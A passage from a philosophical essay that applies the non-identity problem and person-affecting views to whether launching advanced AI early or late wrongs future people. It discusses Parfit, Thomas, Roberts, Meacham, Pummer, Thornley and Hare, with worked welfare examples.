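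The second premise is a factual claim whose truth depends on when someone is born. It could easily be false for a baby born ten months after the decision, but it is almost certainly true for Mira. The third premise is true by definition in outcome B, and Parfit's reasoning about depletion supports the fourth.

The non-identity argument excuses only the people who chose the launch date. The rulers who silence Mira still wrong her, because she would be better off if they stopped. A government that hurries the launch and then oppresses people cannot defend the oppression by pointing out that nobody under its rule would have existed otherwise.

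Careless work during the launch may also be harder to excuse than the haste itself. Suppose an engineer leaves a hidden flaw in a system that will go into service on the same day either way, and the flaw does no damage until 2130. This case is much more like the broken glass. Fixing the flaw might have kept her at work for an extra hour, but most of the people alive a century later could well be the same after such a small change. She may therefore have made many of the flaw's victims worse off than they would have been if she had fixed it.

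Some writers accept the argument's conclusion that there is no objection to depletion, but Parfit finds this very implausible. He thinks a great fall in the quality of life must give us some reason not to choose depletion, and he calls the task of explaining that reason the non-identity problem.

He also argues that the objection to depletion is just as strong as it would be if our choice didn't affect who will live. To support this, he imagines that there is only enough money for one of two medical programmes, each of which would prevent 1,000 children a year from being born with a certain disability. The first tests pregnant women and treats those with a condition that would disable the child. The second tests women before they conceive and advises those with a different condition to wait two months, by which time it will have gone away.

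Parfit compares two medical programmes, one that tests women during pregnancy and one that tests them before conception. If the government cancels the first, 1,000 children a year will have a disability that doctors could have spared them. If it cancels the second, just as many children will have the disability, but they would never have existed if their mothers had waited to conceive. Parfit judges the programmes equally worthwhile. He admits that some people disagree, though he knows more who agree with him.

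Parfit's verdict is hard to resist when we imagine a health minister choosing between the two programmes. On a narrow view, however, the programmes differ enormously, because only the pregnancy tests make anyone better off. Someone who agrees with him has a good reason to doubt narrow views, but still needs to explain why the later people matter equally when the decision changes who they are.

That explanation must also cover decisions that change how many people ever live. In the medical case, both programmes lead to the same number of births, whereas an early launch of advanced AI could end humanity, or change how many children people want and how long they live. Parfit did not claim to have a theory that solves the problem when the number of people can change.

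### Extinction, misrule and misery

The table shows whether, on each view, what would happen to contingent people is a further reason against haste. It excludes harm to existing and other necessary people, which can count against haste in all three outcomes.

| View | A: extinction | B: lives worth living but much worse | C: lives not worth living |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts only people alive now | no | no | no |
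| Counts only necessary people | no | no | no |
| Narrow view with the asymmetry | no | no | yes |
| Wide view with the asymmetry | no | yes | yes |
| Impersonal view | yes | yes | yes |

**Outcome A.** If everyone dies on the day of the launch, there are no later people whose lives we could compare with anything, so the non-identity argument doesn't apply. The lost generations don't count here because of neutrality about creating happy people. *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term* (Thomas 2019) explains the usual motivation for this neutrality: if we create someone who has a bad life, she has a complaint against us, but if we fail to create someone who would have had a good life, there is nobody to complain. Thomas suggests that there might be 10^16 future people if things go smoothly. Under neutrality, their absence doesn't require us to prevent extinction, and the loss that still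 counts is the deaths of about eight billion people.

A solution to the non-identity problem might therefore not help us explain what is wrong with outcome A. Even if we could explain why it is wrong to create Mira instead of somebody with a better life, we would still not have explained why it is wrong to create nobody at all.

The two problems can overlap if extinction takes time. Suppose that an AI launched in 2030 appears safe and then kills everyone in 2040. By then, up to 1.2 billion children conceived after the launch will have been born. If their short lives were happy, and they would never have existed without the early launch, the non-identity argument implies that the launch did not wrong them. I find it hard to believe that their deaths give us no reason to object to the launch, and this seems to me as strong a counterexample as depletion.

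In Outcome B, the argument applies in full to everyone born late enough. Thomas uses an example that fits AI well, in which Adam stands for the present generation, and Eve, Cain and Abel for later people. In the first option, Eve, Cain and Abel have slightly good lives. In the second, Adam is a little worse off, but three different people with better lives replace them. If we go by complaints, Adam has one against the second option and nobody has one against the first, so we ought to choose the first, which is the verdict of a narrow view.

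Suppose the first option is an early launch and the second is a delay. If the delay would leave people alive today at all worse off overall, a narrow view requires the early launch, even though later people would have much better lives with the delay. A wide view can favour the delay because it compares Eve, Cain and Abel with the people who would take their place.

Even on a narrow view, misrule can give us a strong reason for delay if it begins soon after the launch. More than eight billion people alive today might live under it, and nearly all of them would have existed either way. If the new medicine works, they might live under it for centuries. But their complaints end when they die, and nobody born later can add to them. A regime that oppressed them for their whole lives would be no worse on this view if it lasted another million years. A regime that treated them well and became oppressive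 only after their deaths would not be objectionable on this view.

In outcome C, the third premise is false, so the argument fails. The asymmetry is the reason against haste. In another of Thomas's examples, Eve, Cain and Abel have slightly bad lives in the first option, and different people with good lives replace them in the second. Adam is still worse off in the second option, but Eve, Cain and Abel now have complaints against the first that could easily outweigh his complaint against the second. Thomas expects all kinds of views to favour the second option. He thinks that reducing the number and severity of bad lives has especially wide support among ways to help the long-term future.

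This reason could be very strong. Suppose that haste raises the chance of outcome C by one percentage point, and that ten billion people would live in misery over the next century if C happened. Haste would then add 100 million expected miserable lives. If the misery spread through space, the numbers could be as large as those in Bostrom's impersonal argument for safety. His cautious estimate implies 10^23 people at a time, and even a one-in-a-trillion chance that they are all miserable comes to 100 billion expected miserable lives. The asymmetry may therefore reintroduce the astronomical numbers that some people adopt a person-affecting view to avoid.

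A small risk of misery counts for less if good lives can offset bad ones, and Thomas thinks it plausible that they can. He borrows a distinction from the philosopher Joshua Gert between reasons that require us to do something and reasons that only justify it. The good lives Eve and Cain would have cannot require us to create them, but might justify creating them along with Abel, whose life would be slightly bad.

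Thomas also proposes principles for dealing with risk, whose implications we can illustrate with a small lottery. Imagine 50 possible people and 50 equally likely tickets. If we draw one particular ticket, all 50 people will be miserable; otherwise, they will all have good lives. Each person therefore has a 2% chance of misery. Under one of Thomas's principles, it makes no difference if we assign a different unlucky ticket to each person, since each still has a 2% chance. Exactly one person will then be miserable whichever ticket we draw. Under another principle, it makes no difference who that is, so we can suppose that it is always the same person. Together, the principles imply that we must treat a 2% risk that everyone will be miserable like the certainty that one person in 50 will be.

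If good lives can offset bad ones, a narrow view of this kind may permit a launch with a 2% chance of outcome C, because the good lives expected in the other 98% of cases can justify it. This holds even if a delay could have halved the risk for a different group of people. On a view where good lives never offset bad ones, the 2% risk counts in full, as does any risk of misery that remains after a delay.

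The stricter view already implies that it would be wrong to let humanity continue, so it might even give some reason to favour a reckless launch that killed everyone. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew reaches a related conclusion for a different reason, arguing that sufficiently risk-averse people should favour extinction because it rules out a long, miserable future.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, reply that working directly against causes of a miserable future, such as permanent totalitarianism, may be more effective. They argue that, for the same reduction in the chance of misery, it is better to make a decent future more likely than to make extinction more likely. They add that trying to bring about extinction could itself increase the chance of a miserable future, because people would be unlikely to die out voluntarily and the alternatives are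 violent. Similarly, rushing to launch advanced AI does not let anyone choose extinction over tyranny, and carelessness could make both more likely.

### Earlier cures do not benefit later people either

Advocates of speed also often appeal to later generations, arguing that with every year of delay, more children suffer from diseases that advanced AI could have cured. Suppose that the world waits until 2060 to launch advanced AI, and that a boy called Jonah, born in 2050, dies of leukaemia at eight. An AI launched in 2030 would have found a cure by then. But if the launch had gone ahead in 2030, Jonah's parents would almost certainly have had a different child or never have met, so the delay was not worse for Jonah, even if his parents feel that it killed him.

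Parfit makes the same point about conservation. Conserving resources would not have benefited the people who live after depletion, since they would never have existed. Likewise, an early launch would not have benefited Jonah, since he would never have existed. The children who are born after an early launch and never get leukaemia are not better off because of it either, since they would not have existed without it.

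If we can benefit people by causing them to exist, the early launch would benefit the healthy children who are born because of it, but the delay would benefit Jonah, who had eight good years. So this idea does not help either side. To say which policy does more good, we would have to compare the benefits to different people, which goes beyond asking whether a decision is better or worse for each person it affects.

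The non-identity problem does not affect the case for speed based on people alive today. A woman alive now who dies of cancer in 2035 would have existed with or without a delay, and an earlier cure might have saved her. The life expectancy calculations in the earlier sections count only people alive today. But advocates of speed cannot also claim that a ten-year delay deprives all 1.3 billion people born during it of a cure. That is true only of the roughly 100 million already conceived when the delay begins, and of the shrinking share of later babies who would have been born without it.

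Jonah does have a claim once he exists. If the world reconsiders the delay in 2055, when he is five, and decides to wait until 2060 instead of launching at once, that decision is worse for him. He would also have a complaint if the world launched a dangerous system in 2055 and it killed him. So each time the decision comes up again, both supporters and opponents of delay can appeal to the interests of more people. If a government sets a ten-year delay in 2030 and renews it in 2040, the second decision has to take into account more than a billion children who could not have complained about the first.

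Lives not worth living are an exception to this, and they do not always favour delay. Some babies are born with incurable conditions that cause severe pain and an early death. If an earlier launch would lead to fewer such births, or to treatments that made those lives worth living, the asymmetry gives us a reason to hurry. A delay has to reduce the risk of outcome C by enough to outweigh the misery people would suffer during it.

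## Replies based on harm, rights and matched people

Some philosophers think that someone like Mira, born under misrule after an early launch, has a complaint. They often deny the first premise of the non-identity argument, that a decision wrongs someone born later only if it is worse for her than the alternative would have been. People complain about pain, insults and broken promises without first working out how their lives would otherwise have gone.

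### Harm that leaves nobody worse off

Seana Shiffrin imagines a heavy gold bar falling from the sky as a gift and hitting the recipient on the head. He is better off overall, but the bar has still harmed him. Elizabeth Harman holds that an act harms a person if it causes her to be in a bad state, such as pain, disease, disability or death, whether or not she would otherwise have been better off. *The Nonidentity Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that on this view parents harm a child by conceiving her with a painful genetic disorder, even if her life is worth living and she could not have existed without the disorder.

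The same principle covers Mira if the regime's police beat her or its neglected hospitals leave her ill. The launch helped cause those bad states, which is a reason against it. But the regime mainly denies Mira freedom, and a lack of freedom is not on Harman's list unless it also makes her suffer. Outcome B may be bad mostly because people lack good things, so an account based on bad states could miss much of what is wrong with it.

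Other philosophers say that we harm or wrong a child by creating her with a quality of life below some threshold. Bonnie Steinbock sets the threshold at a decent minimum, meaning a reasonable prospect of the things that make human lives good, such as pleasure, learning and relationships. Mira seems to reach it. Eduardo Rivera-López suggests a normal quality of life, but it is hard to say what would be normal in 2090. By today's standards, a citizen of a rich dictatorship with excellent AI medicine might be doing well. If we instead compare Mira's life with how people would have lived after a delay, we are judging it by other people's lives, which a narrow person-affecting view does not allow.

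The most serious worry is that these accounts imply that nearly all procreation is wrong. Every child will feel pain and die, so on Harman's list all parents harm their children. Pummer (2024), in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, argues that the problem is hard to avoid if all moral reasons are of the kind that can make an act obligatory. If the happiness in a child's life gives no reason to create her, then an hour of toothache makes it wrong to have her. If it does give such a reason, then we can have a duty to create happy children.

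A defender can say that the good in a life justifies the harm in it unless we could have produced similar goods with less harm. Ordinary parents can still justify having a child, since any child they might have will suffer somewhat. But the harm from hurrying the launch is not justified if waiting would have led to about as many lives, just as good but with less suffering. This seems the best way to save the account, though it again relies on comparing Mira with people who would have existed in her place.

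Matthew Hanser objects that similar reasoning gives the wrong answer about rescues. Suppose we can save only one of two strangers, Dylan or Ester. Each would have 60 more happy years, but Dylan would also have six months of suffering. It seems harsh to say that we must save Ester. Pummer answers that Dylan already has a strong claim to be rescued, which can make it permissible to choose him. Nobody in 2030 has a claim to be conceived in 2090, so we do not have to be even-handed between the people who might be conceived then.

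### Rights that a person would waive

James Woodward argues that an act can violate a person's rights even if it is good for her on balance. In one of his examples, an airline agent refuses to sell Smith a ticket because of his race, and the plane then crashes and kills everyone on board. The agent's refusal saves Smith's life but still violates his right not to suffer discrimination.

Gregory Kavka's case of the slave child applies this thought to people who do not exist yet. A couple sign a $50,000 contract with a rich man to conceive a child and hand it over at birth to be his slave. The child's life is worth living, and without the contract the couple would have had a different child or none. On a rights view, the couple have still wronged the child, because everyone has a right not to be a slave.

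In outcome B, the rulers violate Mira's rights to speak, travel and take part in politics. If the people who launched AI early could foresee this, they share responsibility for putting her in a position where her rights would be violated. Unlike Harman's list of bad states, this rights-based reply does not depend on whether Mira suffers, so it explains what is wrong with a comfortable dictatorship. It is less helpful if citizens in outcome B are free but their lives are much poorer or shorter than they could have been, unless people have a right to something close to the best available start.

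Parfit objects that Mira would waive the right. If she is glad to be alive and does not regret the launch, she can hardly hold it against anyone. Similarly, a surgeon who opens an unconscious patient's chest to save his life does not wrong him, since we can assume the patient would consent. David Velleman replies that a child who is glad to have been born has not thereby given up her right to be born into good enough circumstances.

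The comparison with the surgeon is also weaker than it looks. We presume the patient's consent because he already exists and will die without the operation. Mira did not exist before 2030, so she had no interests that called for a launch. Many person-affecting theorists believe that existing cannot be better for someone than never existing. If they are right, the launch gave Mira no benefit for which she would have waived her rights. People who think existence can be a benefit will find Parfit's objection more persuasive, but even they might say that someone can be glad to be alive without forgiving whoever brought that about.

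The rights view may also condemn acts that seem permissible. Suppose a couple are slaves who cannot escape, and any child of theirs will be a slave. Few people would say that they act wrongly by having one. One answer is that the couple with the contract exploit their child for money, whereas the enslaved couple do not. People who launch AI early to obtain cures and wealth for themselves, while their successors lose their freedom, look more like the first couple. They also help to create the regime, whereas parents who live under it do not. But the charge of exploitation would not apply to a reckless launch that benefited nobody, and such a launch would hardly be less wrong.

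### The odds against any particular person

Melinda Roberts accepts the premise that a wrong must be worse for somebody, but questions how the argument treats the unlikelihood of any particular person's existence. *The Non-identity Fallacy* (2007) addresses what she calls "can't-expect-better" problems, which include Parfit's depletion example. According to the argument, Mira could not have expected anything better than the life she has, because without the early launch she would almost certainly not have existed. But on the day of the decision, her existence was just as unlikely with the launch, because her parents had to be born, meet and conceive at exactly the right moment whichever policy the world chose.

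Suppose a woman wins a lottery with a ticket she bought on Tuesday. A ticket for Wednesday's draw would almost certainly have lost, but buying on Tuesday did not improve her chances. If Wednesday's prize was twice as large, Wednesday was the better day to buy. The non-identity argument seems to rest on the mistake of comparing the Tuesday ticket's result with the Wednesday ticket's odds.

Suppose that, before the decision, Mira has a one in 10^30 chance of existing under either policy. Her welfare would be 40 if she were born after an early launch and 90 if she were born after a delay. If we score non-existence as zero, her expected welfare is 40/10^30 with the launch and 90/10^30 with the delay. The early launch is therefore worse for her in expectation, so she has a complaint that counts under the first premise.

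Mira's complaint is tiny, because her expected loss is only 50/10^30. If ten billion people live under the regime and each has lost that much, their total loss is 5/10^19, which is less than the harm of one person's mild headache. We get a sensible total only by adding up the losses of everyone who might have existed. If each possible person has a one in 10^30 chance of existing and the population is ten billion, there are about 10^40 possible people, and together they lose 500 billion. Nearly all of them will never exist under either policy. A view that counts their lost chances of a better life should presumably also count their lost chances of any life. It would then treat extinction as a vast loss to possible people, which person-affecting theorists wanted to avoid.

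The equal odds of existing are also an assumption. If an early launch led to three times as many births, each possible person would be three times as likely to exist. Their expected welfare would then be higher under the regime that follows an early launch (120/10^30) than with delay (90/10^30).

Roberts takes this approach in *Modal Ethics Part I The Nonidentity Problem* (2016), a draft that discusses cases such as Kavka's pleasure pill, which a parent takes for enjoyment just before conceiving a child who will be disabled as a result. She argues that we can condemn the parent without giving up the person-affecting intuition, and that where her diagnosis does not fit a case, the choice is not clearly wrong. Her argument about odds shows that the people who hurried cannot tell Mira she owes them her life, since they did nothing to make her existence likely. But it does not give Mira a complaint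 large enough to justify a delay with serious downsides.

### Matching people across outcomes

Wide views need a rule for deciding which better-off person replaces which worse-off one, and Meacham, in *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations*, supplies one. He starts from the philosopher David Lewis's account of what might have been. On that account, "Bob could have been a plumber" is true if some other possible world contains a plumber who resembles Bob in the right ways, whom Lewis calls Bob's counterpart. Lewis lets the relevant resemblance vary with the conversation. Meacham wants moral verdicts to be more stable than that, so he fixes the matching with four conditions:

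1. Nobody has more than one match in another outcome, and no two people share a match.
2. Anyone who exists before the decision is matched with someone whose history up to then is exactly the same, which in practice means herself.
3. The matching covers as many people as possible.
4. If several matchings are left, we use one that makes the harm done by the option as small as possible.

An option harms each person who exists in it by the amount her welfare falls below the highest level that she or her match reaches on any available option. If she has no match in some outcome, her welfare there counts as zero. The option's total harm is the sum of these shortfalls, and we may choose an option only if no other does less harm.

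The four people from the earlier example show how this works when the two populations are equal in size. With an early launch, Ana has 60, Ben has 70 and Dee has 40. With a delay, Ana has 50, Ben has 85 and Cai has 90. Ana and Ben are matched with themselves, and Dee with Cai. The launch does 65 units of harm, because it leaves Ben 15 below what he would have with a delay and Dee 50 below Cai. The delay does 10 units of harm, all to Ana. On this view we must therefore delay, mainly because of Dee's low welfare, even though Dee could never have had Cai's life.

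The rule also gives attractive answers in some cases with unequal numbers. Meacham compares ten people at welfare 100 with a much larger population at welfare 1. Ten of the larger group are matched with the ten happy people and each fall 99 short, for a total harm of 990. The rest have no match and have lives worth living, so they add no harm. Under the rule, we may not choose the larger population over the smaller, happier one, no matter how many people the larger one contains, so a regime could not justify poor lives just by creating more of them.

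Meacham's rule could, however, excuse some launches that lead to oppression. Suppose that an early launch leads to 20 billion later people, half of them favoured, with a welfare of 90, and half oppressed, with a welfare of 5. A delay leads to only ten billion people, all at 90. The fourth condition matches the favoured half with these ten billion, so none of the favoured falls short, and the oppressed have no match. Leaving aside anyone alive at the launch, the launch therefore harms no one under the rule. If the delay had also led to 20 billion people at 90, each oppressed person would have fallen 85 short, and the launch would have been wrong under the rule. It is hard to believe that the oppressed have no complaint just because fewer people would have lived in the better world.

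Meacham accepts a strict form of the asymmetry, on which we must create nobody if the alternative is to create one person with welfare 5 and another with welfare −5. Critics infer that we should let humanity die out. He replies that realistic choices differ from this case because refusing to have children also changes which later people suffer. He adds that we could measure harm by a person's expected welfare, which is positive for most children. Without some such amendment, the bad lives that follow a safe delay could count under the rule as a reason to prefer no future at all.

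Opponents also doubt that a matched person is the right person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether theories of this kind keep the person-affecting intuition or are "person affecting in name only". My father's first child with another woman would not have been me, even if a rule matched us. Meacham lets readers call his view merely "person-affecting-ish", and says that even those who reject counterpart theory could use the matching procedure, though it would then be less well motivated. "Person-affecting-ish" seems a fair description in Mira's case, because the rule can require us to prevent her life under misrule, but the better life it compares hers with would have belonged to somebody else.

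Adding an option can also change whether an existing option is permissible. Meacham thinks this is a strength, and supports it with three possible populations: ten people at welfare level 10; ten at 10 with ten more at 5; and twenty at 9. Many people would accept that, given only two of these options, we may choose either the first or the second, must choose the third over the second, and must choose the first over the third. No fixed ranking agrees with all three judgments. When all three populations are available, the harms under his rule are 0, 40 and 10 respectively, so we must choose the first. A minister who asks whether it would be wrong to launch now therefore needs to know which delays are available.

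### Suffering that requires and happiness that permits

Pummer, like Thomas, distinguishes reasons that require an act from reasons that only permit it, but he applies the distinction to the good and bad parts of a life instead of to how good the life is overall. For example, we must save a stranger from a boulder if we only have to press a button. But if we would lose both legs in saving the stranger, that loss gives us a reason that permits us to refuse without requiring us to.

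Pummer holds that the suffering in a possible life gives us a requiring reason not to create that life, even if it would be happy on the whole. The happiness gives us a permitting reason to create it, but not a requiring one. So we may create Amy, who would have 60 happy years and six months of suffering, but we don't have to. This view avoids the conclusion that ordinary parents act wrongly by having children.

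If we could also create Bobby, who would have 60 happy years and no suffering, Amy's suffering would still count against creating her. Her happiness would no longer make creating her permissible, because on Pummer's view it permits us to choose her over Bobby only if she would have more happiness than he would. It would therefore be wrong to create Amy, but we could still permissibly create nobody. Pummer's argument needs only the claim that Amy's suffering counts against creating her from her own point of view, not that creating her wrongs her overall.

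If misrule causes fear and cruelty, Pummer's view applies directly to outcome B. The people who live after a delay would suffer less and be at least as happy, so we have a reason to prefer that they exist instead of Mira's generation. The view does not require anyone to ensure that later generations exist, and Pummer says that the happiness of possible people puts no moral pressure on us to avoid extinction.

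The hardest case for the view is a gentle dictatorship whose subjects never suffer. Suppose that Amy would have 40 happy years, Bobby would have 60, and neither would feel any pain or frustration. Pummer says we may create either. He argues that people who disagree are probably imagining some suffering without noticing it, and he asks us to picture Amy contented on a distant planet, never even slightly bored. His argument has some force for a solitary stranger, but less for a society whose rulers have used drugs or clever machines to remove all discontent, because many people fear such a society for its lack of freedom and achievement.

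All real lives contain some suffering, so Pummer adds a principle for such cases. Suppose Amy would have 40 happy years and Bobby 60, each with six months of suffering. Bobby's extra happiness can partly "silence", or weaken, the reason his suffering gives against creating him. The reason against creating Amy keeps its full strength, so it is wrong to create her. Pummer supports silencing with another case, in which pressing a button will save a stranger from a broken toe and create a person with 60 happy years and six months of suffering. He thinks we must press it. If the suffering kept its full weight, it would outweigh the broken toe, and we could refuse.

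Silencing lets happiness matter indirectly, but it limits how much a delay can be worth. Bobby's 20 extra years count only by cancelling up to six months of suffering. If people alive today must make a real sacrifice for a delay, the reason to delay can be no stronger than the reason to prevent the suffering in the worse future, however much happiness that future lacks. Pummer's view therefore supports a delay that would prevent a cruel regime much more strongly than one that would prevent a merely mediocre future. He leaves open how to weigh such reasons against the interests of existing people.

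### Thornley's dilemma

Thornley argues that every view on which creating happy people is neutral has at least one flaw. He starts with a choice like the one between Unhealthy and Healthy: we can create Amy at welfare 1 or Bobby at welfare 100, and narrow views permit either. He then adds the option of creating both at welfare 10 and calls this three-option case Expanded Non-Identity.

| Option | Amy | Bobby |
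|---|---|---|
| Amy alone | 1 | does not exist |
| Bobby alone | does not exist | 100 |
| Both | 10 | 10 |

A narrow view has to take a position on all three options, and each position has a cost:

- If we may still create Amy alone, we may leave her with 1 when she could have had 10, although the only other effect of helping her would be to create a second person with a good life.
- If we may create both, we may cut Bobby's welfare from 100 to 10 in order to add a mediocre life. Even total utilitarianism forbids this, since it lowers the total from 100 to 20.
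- If we may create only Bobby, then adding an option that we must not choose has made it wrong to choose Amy alone, which was permissible before.

Thornley compares the last position to an old joke about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who orders apple pie instead of blueberry. When the waiter returns to say there is also cherry, Morgenbesser replies that in that case he will have the blueberry.

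Defenders of narrow views can reasonably choose the last position. When we can create both people, Amy can complain that she could have had 10, and Bobby has a larger complaint against being created with her. Creating Bobby alone is the only option that leaves nobody with a complaint. Thornley replies that we would then be responding to a complaint made for Amy's sake by not creating her at all, which does nothing for her. He also points out that if every such complaint counts against having a child, it is wrong to have twins, since each twin could have had slightly more of her parents' attention.

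His second case, Two-Shot Non-Identity, targets wide views, which require us to create Bobby when the choice is between him and Amy. Suppose that we first decide whether to create Amy at 1, and then decide whether to create Bobby at 100. Neutrality permits us to create Amy and then decline to create Bobby. But then Amy exists and Bobby does not, which is the outcome that wide views forbid when we choose between them directly.

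Thornley imagines two levers. Pulling the left one creates Amy, and pulling the right one prevents Bobby's existence. On a wide view, it is wrong to pull both if they are tied together so that we must pull both or neither. If the view permits pulling one after the other when they are separate, then whether it is wrong to pull both depends on whether they are tied together. A wide view could instead require anyone who has created Amy to create Bobby too. In that case, a woman whose first child had a hard life might be obliged to have a happier one decades later, and a woman who once declined to have a very happy child might be forbidden to have a slightly less happy one.

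The dilemma affects the replies differently. Appeals to harm and rights can explain what is wrong with creating Amy, but not why we should create Bobby once she exists, because her fate is already settled. Their defenders can say that the mistake was to create Amy at such a low level of welfare, but that answer fails if we raise her welfare to 50, a decent life that violates no right. Roberts's point about odds does not help here, because the outcomes are certain, and Thornley lists her among those who accept the narrow verdict. Meacham's rule avoids the problem for narrow views. But because he measures harm at the time of each choice, his rule seems to permit both steps in the two-shot case and to forbid pulling the tied levers.

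Pummer's view faces both halves of the problem. If none of the lives contains suffering, his rules let us create Amy alone rather than Bobby alone. But if we can also create both, creating Amy alone becomes wrong, because the option of creating both defeats it, even though that option is also wrong. If Amy's life contains suffering, his view forbids choosing her over Bobby, yet apparently allows us to create her and later decline to create him. His view does avoid the objection about twins, because it counts a twin's complaint as a reason to treat her better rather than a reason to have no twins.

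The most promising defence of wide views is that tying the levers together with string changes the options. When the levers are separate, we can create both people or neither, so creating Amy does not stop us from creating Bobby. Thornley replies with four buttons, one for each combination. The defence implies that we may press the button for Amy alone even when the button for Bobby alone is beside it, which supporters of wide views will not want to accept. This is a real problem for the theory, but it matters little to the choice of a launch date. As with the tied levers, we cannot have both the people who would live after a launch in 2030 and the people who would live after one in 2040.

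Thornley concludes that we should give up neutrality and accept that, other things being equal, we must create people who would have good lives. Many readers will find that at least as hard to believe as the claim about the levers. His cases show that neutrality has consequences that are hard to accept, but they don't settle whether those consequences are reason enough to give it up.

### Parfit's impersonal answer

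Parfit compares outcomes without looking for a victim. Under his claim Q, if the same number of people would live in either of two outcomes, the worse outcome is the one in which people have the lower quality of life, whoever they are. His verdict on the two medical programmes illustrates a further claim, the No-Difference View. Jonsson, drawing on Tim Mulgan, explains that on this view, if we think a choice affects a fixed group of people and then discover that it changes which people will exist, our judgment of the choice should stay the same.

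In a shortened version of Jonsson's numbers for the depletion case, one person lives in each of ten periods. With conservation, each has a welfare of 2, while with depletion the first two have 3 and the other eight have 1. On the No-Difference View, we treat whoever is born in a given period as if she were the same person in both outcomes. Depletion then gives two people a gain of 1 and eight people a loss of 1, so conservation is better, with a total of 20 rather than 14. If early and late launches of advanced AI led to equally large populations, outcome B would count against haste in the same way.

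Claim Q doesn't apply when the number of people differs between outcomes, as it might after an early launch, and it is difficult to extend to those cases. Adding up everyone's welfare leads back to total utilitarianism and what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that enough lives barely worth living would be better than fewer wonderful ones. Averaging welfare instead implies that it can be wrong to have a very happy child because everybody else is even happier. A third theory counts a life as adding value only if its welfare exceeds a level well above zero, but this can make a population of good lives below that level worse than a population of miserable ones.

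A person-affecting theorist objects, more basically, that Q leaves out what we owe to particular people. A company that carelessly poisons a river owes it to the people downstream to stop. But if Q gives the only reason haste is wrong, we have made the world worse without failing Mira or anybody else, and she has no more right to resent our haste than a stranger would. The theorist may also worry that Q threatens neutrality about creating happy people. If it is worse for people with mediocre lives to exist in place of happier people, it may also be worse for nobody to exist in place of those happier people. Q does not strictly imply this, because it applies only when the same number of people would exist in both outcomes.

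David Boonin accepts that haste leading to outcome B wrongs nobody and so is not wrong. He suggests that we find this hard to believe because people who are badly off have usually lost something, and we carry our reaction over to unusual cases where they have not. But many philosophers have kept the distinction between being badly off and having lost something in mind for forty years and still think that depletion is wrong.

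A person can also accept that the quality of later lives matters but deny that it matters as much as effects on particular people. Jeff McMahan, for example, weighs the good of adding a happy third child to a family against the burdens on the two existing children, and treats these as different kinds of reason. Someone who gives extra weight to particular people might prefer Parfit's pregnancy tests to his advice before conception if each would prevent 1,000 cases of disability, but might switch if the advice would prevent 3,000. She could also support a delay that slightly burdens people alive today and makes later lives much better, but reject one that requires the living to give up nearly as much as their successors would gain.

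## Obligations to whoever will exist

When we tell Parfit's 14-year-old girl that waiting would be better for her child, we are correct if "her child" means whichever child she ends up having. Parfit saw this but thought it gave her no reason to wait. Hare, in his paper criticizing actualism, argues that it does give her a reason.

### Two ways to read a description

The sentence "Nora wants to meet her new neighbour" can mean two things. Perhaps Nora has heard that a famous pianist is buying the house next door, and she wants to meet him. If the sale falls through, she will still want to meet him, although he will not be her neighbour. Or she may know nothing about the buyer and simply like to know who lives next door. If the pianist drops out and a dentist buys the house, she will want to meet the dentist. Philosophers call Nora's wish *de re* (Latin for "about the thing") when it is about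 the pianist, and *de dicto* ("about what is said") when it is about whoever moves in.

Obligations can be de re or de dicto. A father has a de re obligation to his son Tom if he owes it to that particular boy. A night nurse has a de dicto obligation to look after the patient in bed six, whoever that is tonight.

Hare applies the distinction to outcomes. Outcome S is *de dicto better* for the F than outcome T if whoever is the F in S fares better than whoever is the F in T. S is *de re better* for the F if the person who is actually the F fares better in S than in T. An outcome can be better in one sense but not the other. Hare illustrates this with a joke, which *Assessing the Person-Affecting Approach to the Non-Identity Problem* (Harrington, 2022) traces to Narveson. Zsa Zsa boasts that she keeps her husband young and healthy almost forever by getting a new one every five years. This is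 de dicto better for her husband's health, but not de re better, because it does nothing for the men she divorces.

Often, nobody should care about de dicto betterness. If I befriend a man with cancer, my newest friend is less healthy than he would have been if I had befriended someone else, but that is no reason to avoid sick people. Hare also imagines standing between two offices, with the healthier colleague on his left. If he turned round, that colleague would be on his right, which would make things de dicto better for the nearest person to his right. Parfit made a similar point about a general who always ends up on the winning side because he deserts to the enemy when he is about to lose. Parfit concluded that the de dicto reading of "her child" does not appeal to any familiar moral principle. Hare accepts that de dicto betterness is irrelevant in cases like these but denies that it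 always is.

### Mary and the safety officer

In the version of Hare's parent case that Harrington discusses, a doctor tells Mary that if she conceives now, her child will have serious and incurable health problems but a life worth living. If she takes pills for two months and then conceives, her child will be healthy. Mary finds the pills too much trouble, conceives at once, and has a daughter, Mariette. If she had waited, she would have had a different child. Mary has made things de dicto worse for her child, though not de re worse for Mariette.

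To show that this can matter, Hare describes Tess, a state official responsible for the car features that protect people in a crash. Tess introduces strict seat belt rules. A year later, she finds that injuries have become less severe and congratulates herself.

Hare then imagines a critic telling Tess that she has failed at her job, which was to make things better for accident victims. Crashes depend on split-second timing, the critic argues, and people now spend a few seconds fastening their seat belts before they drive off. Most of last year's victims would not have crashed if they had left home five seconds earlier, so Tess's rules have made things worse for the people she was supposed to help.

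The complaint is absurd, but it is hard to answer on a de re reading of Tess's job. Suppose that without the rules, 1,000 people would have crashed and each lost 30 points of health. With the rules, a different 1,000 people crash and each loses 10. Every actual victim is 10 points worse off than she would have been without the rules. But if Tess had done nothing, the people who crashed would each have been 30 points worse off than with the rules. Whatever she does, including scattering nails on the roads, will be de re worse for the people who then crash. Hare answers that Tess did her job well, because the job was to make things de dicto better for accident victims, so that last year's victims would be healthier than the people who would have been victims under another policy.

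Hare thinks that Mary's position is similar, and we can set out his argument as follows:

1. Some roles make it appropriate to have a special concern for how people who fit a certain description fare.
2. If someone in such a role must make a choice that determines who fits the description, she should be guided by what is de dicto better for those people.
3. A prospective parent has such a role, which includes concern for her child's health.
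4. Mary's choice determines who her child will be.
5. Conceiving now is de dicto worse for her child's health than waiting.
6. So Mary should be guided by a concern that counts against conceiving now.

The conclusion leaves open how strong the reason is, but taking pills for two months is a small burden. The argument also allows Mary to have no children. If she never has a child, nobody fits the description "her child", so we cannot say that her child fares worse. The argument is therefore consistent with neutrality about creating happy people, and it still explains why someone who does have a child should care which child she has.

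### Duties to types of people

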